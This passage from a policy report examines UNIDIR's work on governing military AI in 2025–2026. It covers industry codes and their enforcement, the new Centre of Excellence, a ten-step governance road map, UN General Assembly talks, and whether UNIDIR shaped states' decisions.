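Shareholders are a second source of pressure. According to the Geneva Peacebuilding Platform, participants at the investors' discussion in Geneva in May 2026 heard that failing to act on a known risk can increase an investor's responsibility. An investor who was merely linked to harm may come to contribute to it, and under the Guiding Principles those who contribute to harm should help to repair it. The human rights office has contacts among investors that could help UNIDIR. Swissnex's *Beyond Algorithms and Capital* (2026) describes a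 meeting that B-Tech co-organised in Tokyo in April on how investors should deal with human rights risks from AI. It followed similar consultations in New York, São Paulo and Seoul.

The threat of a lawsuit or prosecution might also persuade a company, though the law is unsettled. The law of war applies to armed forces and individuals, and can cover a company's employees if their work is closely connected with a conflict. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (SIPRI, 2026) answers common questions about this. In a precedent from chemical weapons, a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat in 2005 of complicity in war crimes because he had sold Saddam Hussein's government a raw material for mustard gas. The court found that he knew what Iraq was doing with it. A company selling image-recognition software would rarely know so much, and a prosecutor would have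 difficulty proving that it did.

Written guidelines could make such cases slightly easier. In a civil lawsuit, judges often ask what a careful company would have done, and a lawyer could point to a UN text that the industry helped to write. But armies have strong reasons to protect their suppliers, and American courts can excuse a contractor that built equipment to precise specifications approved by the government and warned the government of known dangers.

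### The objection to unenforced codes

Critics of voluntary codes argue that companies sign them for their reputation and carry on as before. Companies could easily engage in the norm signalling that Sweijs and Romansky describe among states, because UNIDIR lists contributors who have not promised to follow the guidelines. A company could appear on a UN web page as a contributor to responsible industry behaviour and still reject every guideline. UNIDIR has published no provisions for monitoring, complaints or a list of companies that have adopted the guidelines.

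Another concern is the companies' influence on the text. In the SIPRI essay *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun warn of participation that "slides into undue influence over policies, norms and standard-setting". They do not want to exclude industry, because states need its technical knowledge. But they argue that a state's formal right to decide does not make its decision independent. The state must also set the terms on which companies take part and understand enough to judge what they tell it, which Blanchard and Bruun call "informed authority". A small foreign ministry with no engineers lacks this authority. If UNIDIR produced weak guidelines, ministries might copy them into contracts in good faith and believe they had dealt with the problem.

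Voluntary codes sometimes become binding in practice, as one did in the private security industry. Security companies signed an international code of conduct in Geneva in 2010, after several had harmed civilians in Iraq. Three years later, governments, companies and campaign groups set up an association to certify and monitor members. The US State Department then made membership a condition for bidding on some of its protection contracts. The AI framework so far has no monitoring body and no large customer that requires companies to follow it.

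Even without them, the partnership with the human rights office may be useful. QUNO, the Quaker United Nations Office, once helped to organise a discussion of the arms industry's responsibilities at a UN forum on business. QUNO said that human rights specialists and arms controllers had each left the subject largely to others. UNIDIR and the human rights office come from these two communities, and they will at least have to agree on what to ask of a supplier.

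### The Centre of Excellence

UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security on 17 June 2026, the last day of the General Assembly's informal exchanges. That morning, UNIDIR, Switzerland and Pakistan held a briefing for diplomats, according to UNIDIR (2026). Reto Wollenmann of the Swiss foreign ministry and Husham Ahmed of Pakistan's mission in Geneva described what they expected from the centre, and UNIDIR invited states to support it.

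Geiss said in October that the centre had received money from all five major nuclear powers, ABC News reported. These include the United States and Russia, which voted against resolution 80/58. The contributions may not show much support for the centre's work, since a modest contribution keeps a government informed without committing it to anything the centre proposes. All five had already given money to UNIDIR in 2025, some of them very little, and ABC gave no figures for the centre.

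Giacomo Persi Paoli told UNIDIR at the launch that the centre's work has three pillars: "knowledge", which is research on emerging risks; "dialogue" between governments, companies, academics, campaigners and international organisations; and "action", which covers training, guidance and practical tools. The centre is largely a new name for work that the Security and Technology Programme was already doing. UNIDIR's website now lists the global conference, the Roundtable, the industry framework and an online portal on AI policy under the centre.

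The main additions are an expert advisory council and a Forum. Companies need an invitation to join the Roundtable, while the Forum is open to any organisation that wants to engage on the subject. UNIDIR planned to open it on 22 October. Two days earlier, Geiss was "vague on exactly what the initiative will do", according to ABC News, but he said the centre would also start work on the misuse of AI by armed groups. He said such groups already used AI to plan and carry out operations and organise supplies.

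The centre is a modest change in the coverage of weapons of mass destruction, which were not among the Roundtable's subjects when it began. At the centre's launch, Persi Paoli's research priorities were AI agents, risks that cross fields, "from cyber to biosecurity", and risks linked to proliferation. By November, the centre's web page at UNIDIR also listed "weapons of mass destruction and counter-proliferation" among its subjects, along with cyber security, disinformation and peace operations.

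The staff list suggests that the subject will remain a small one. UNIDIR names eight people on the centre's team besides Geiss. All eight are in the Security and Technology Programme, one is also in a programme on integrated approaches, and none is in the programme on weapons of mass destruction. The centre could borrow specialists from that programme, most obviously through a joint project on biosecurity, but its own researchers already have to run a conference, write an industry framework and advise governments on autonomous weapons.

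Governments and companies have so far received one of the two practical tools that Persi Paoli mentioned in June. UNIDIR's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026), published on 19 October, covers the technical, legal and political questions states face when writing a strategy for security and defence. The other tool, the AI lexicon recommended in the 2024 policy brief, was still not on UNIDIR's website at the end of October 2026. In November, Persi Paoli was no longer listed on the centre's team and Francesca Bosco was acting head of the programme, so others are probably now responsible for producing the lexicon.

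### The 2025 road map

The centre's tools follow a plan that UNIDIR had already put to governments. In April 2025 it sent the United Nations a submission under resolution 79/239, with a ten-step road map for governing military AI. UNIDIR published a revised version in July. Microsoft and seven governments funded the programme that produced it.

One step is for the UN, two are for regional organisations and seven are for governments. The UN step is the regular process for agreeing on principles and confidence-building measures, which would also organise help for countries with less expertise. Regional bodies would adapt its results to local conditions and share experience with each other. Each government would write a national strategy, set up committees to review AI projects, make clear who is accountable, manage data properly, oversee systems from design to disposal, train its staff and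 update its military manuals. Governments could take any step without waiting for the rest, which makes the plan practical but also allows a state to adopt the easy parts and ignore the principles.

UNIDIR examined what "military" means, because armed forces do different jobs in different countries. In some, soldiers also guard borders, fight organised crime or deliver medicines to remote areas. In others, they mainly prepare for war. UNIDIR sorted operations into armed conflict, other uses of force such as fighting pirates, support for national security, and assistance such as disaster relief. A face-recognition system at a border post would count as military AI in a country where the army runs the post, but as policing in a neighbouring country where the police run it. UNIDIR wanted any international rules to allow for these differences, which it did not see as an obstacle.

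The summary of the published version goes a little further than the submission on rules for states, adding that the agreed principles could later become voluntary norms for states, perhaps as a code of conduct, and a basis for "future multilateral instruments". In September 2026 UNIDIR returned to the idea in *From Cyberspace to AI*, a report on what military AI could learn from the rules for cyberspace. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states' behaviour online, which all UN members later accepted. They include a promise not to damage other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime. States have since accused each other of breaking these norms many times, and such norms give governments grounds to complain but do not stop a determined state.

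### The June 2026 exchanges and the First Committee

States did not settle on any of these ideas at the General Assembly's informal exchanges. According to Klare, participants heard about AI that armies already use, such as the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran in early 2026. Many feared that such systems leave officers less time to think, and that a fault could kill civilians or widen a conflict. Participants proposed a binding ban on AI in targeting, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend.

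Participants largely agreed that further talks would be useful. Si-jin Song, the South Korean ambassador who had spoken at both of UNIDIR's conferences, asked states to use the following months to consider what the General Assembly should do next. Two researchers at a Geneva policy centre wrote in Just Security that the exchanges could lead to a single permanent forum to replace the many existing initiatives, though not easily.

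Participants discussed nuclear weapons, though these were not the main subject. Some warned that building AI into nuclear command and control could escalate a crisis, and many insisted that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. UNIDIR gave the subject less attention in the summary of its road map.

On 30 October 2026, the First Committee adopted a resolution that provides for structured dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. SIPRI reports that states have yet to agree on what they want from the talks on military AI and are to discuss this in Geneva. The full General Assembly still has to vote on the committee's texts, which it usually does in December, and it rarely changes the result. Autonomous weapons remain a separate matter with their own resolution, which Stop Killer Robots announced in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

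### Did UNIDIR influence these decisions?

The main steps since the first global conference follow a clear sequence:

| Date | Step | What it proposed or decided |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | UNIDIR's submission | A UN platform for "regular institutional dialogue" on military AI |
| June 2025 | Secretary-General's report | "A dedicated and inclusive process" |
| December 2025 | Resolution 80/58 | Three days of informal exchanges |
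| June 2026 | Informal exchanges | No agreed text, but broad support for more talks |
| October 2026 | First Committee resolution | Structured dialogues in 2027 and 2028 |

UNIDIR asked for regular talks, and states are now moving towards them. The record shows that UNIDIR had several chances to influence this outcome, but the sequence of events alone does not show that it persuaded the states.

The Secretary-General's staff had UNIDIR's submission when they wrote his report. The submission recommended much the same thing as he did two months later. But his staff also had replies from 31 governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain and others, which the United Nations printed in the annexes. UN officials also had their own reasons to favour a UN process. Nobody outside the drafting team can say whether the Secretary-General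 would have recommended anything different without UNIDIR.

UNIDIR also wrote a briefing note to help states formulate their views, according to Afina and Persi Paoli (2025). The first global conference took place shortly before the deadline for replies, and UNIDIR later described it as a timely chance for participants to "exchange and consolidate views". A ministry that drew on the note or the conference would have had no reason to say so. Researchers could look for UNIDIR's phrases in the 31 replies, but a match would be weak evidence of influence. "Regular institutional dialogue", for instance, comes from earlier UN talks on cyber security, so diplomats could easily have used it without reading UNIDIR's paper.

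UNIDIR published its road map in July 2025, a month after the Secretary-General's report. In 2026, after the vote on resolution 80/58, it published the AISE Markers reports on the first conference. The road map could have affected the Secretary-General's report only through drafts or conversation, and the same is true of the AISE Markers reports and the vote.

UNIDIR's closest link to the resolution was with the governments behind it. In 2025 the Dutch delegation told the First Committee that the Netherlands and South Korea would carry the work on military AI forward, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*. The United Nations transcript shows that South Korea introduced the draft that became resolution 80/58. Both countries had hosted a REAIM summit, and UNIDIR says it advised them as hosts, so its staff probably had better access to these diplomats than most outside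 experts did. Both also fund UNIDIR's technology programme, so the two governments may instead have influenced UNIDIR by paying for research on a subject they had already decided to promote. They had put military AI on the international agenda before the Roundtable met.

The contents of the June exchanges are a better test of UNIDIR's influence. UNIDIR's meetings were distinctive in giving a great deal of time to companies and very little to weapons of mass destruction. In the exchanges, many participants raised nuclear decisions, but companies hardly figured, as Joris and colleagues complained. If UNIDIR had shaped the agenda, one would expect the opposite. The subjects that did overlap, such as human judgment and the law of war, had been standard in the debate on autonomous weapons for a decade. The mandate, which UNODA quotes, required states to discuss the Secretary-General's report,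 so UNIDIR could have had at most an indirect effect through that report.

UNIDIR's influence is easier to document on people who write about industry. The ICRC article on making military AI "lawful by design" cites the industry framework as an example of holding companies to certain standards, although those standards did not yet exist. According to SIPRI, the outcome document of the REAIM summit in A Coruña, where UNIDIR announced its framework, urges governments to strengthen their links with industry when they turn principles into practice. UNIDIR had advised the Spanish hosts and may have influenced that passage, but the idea was already common among the participating states, and neither UNIDIR nor SIPRI attributes the wording to the institute.
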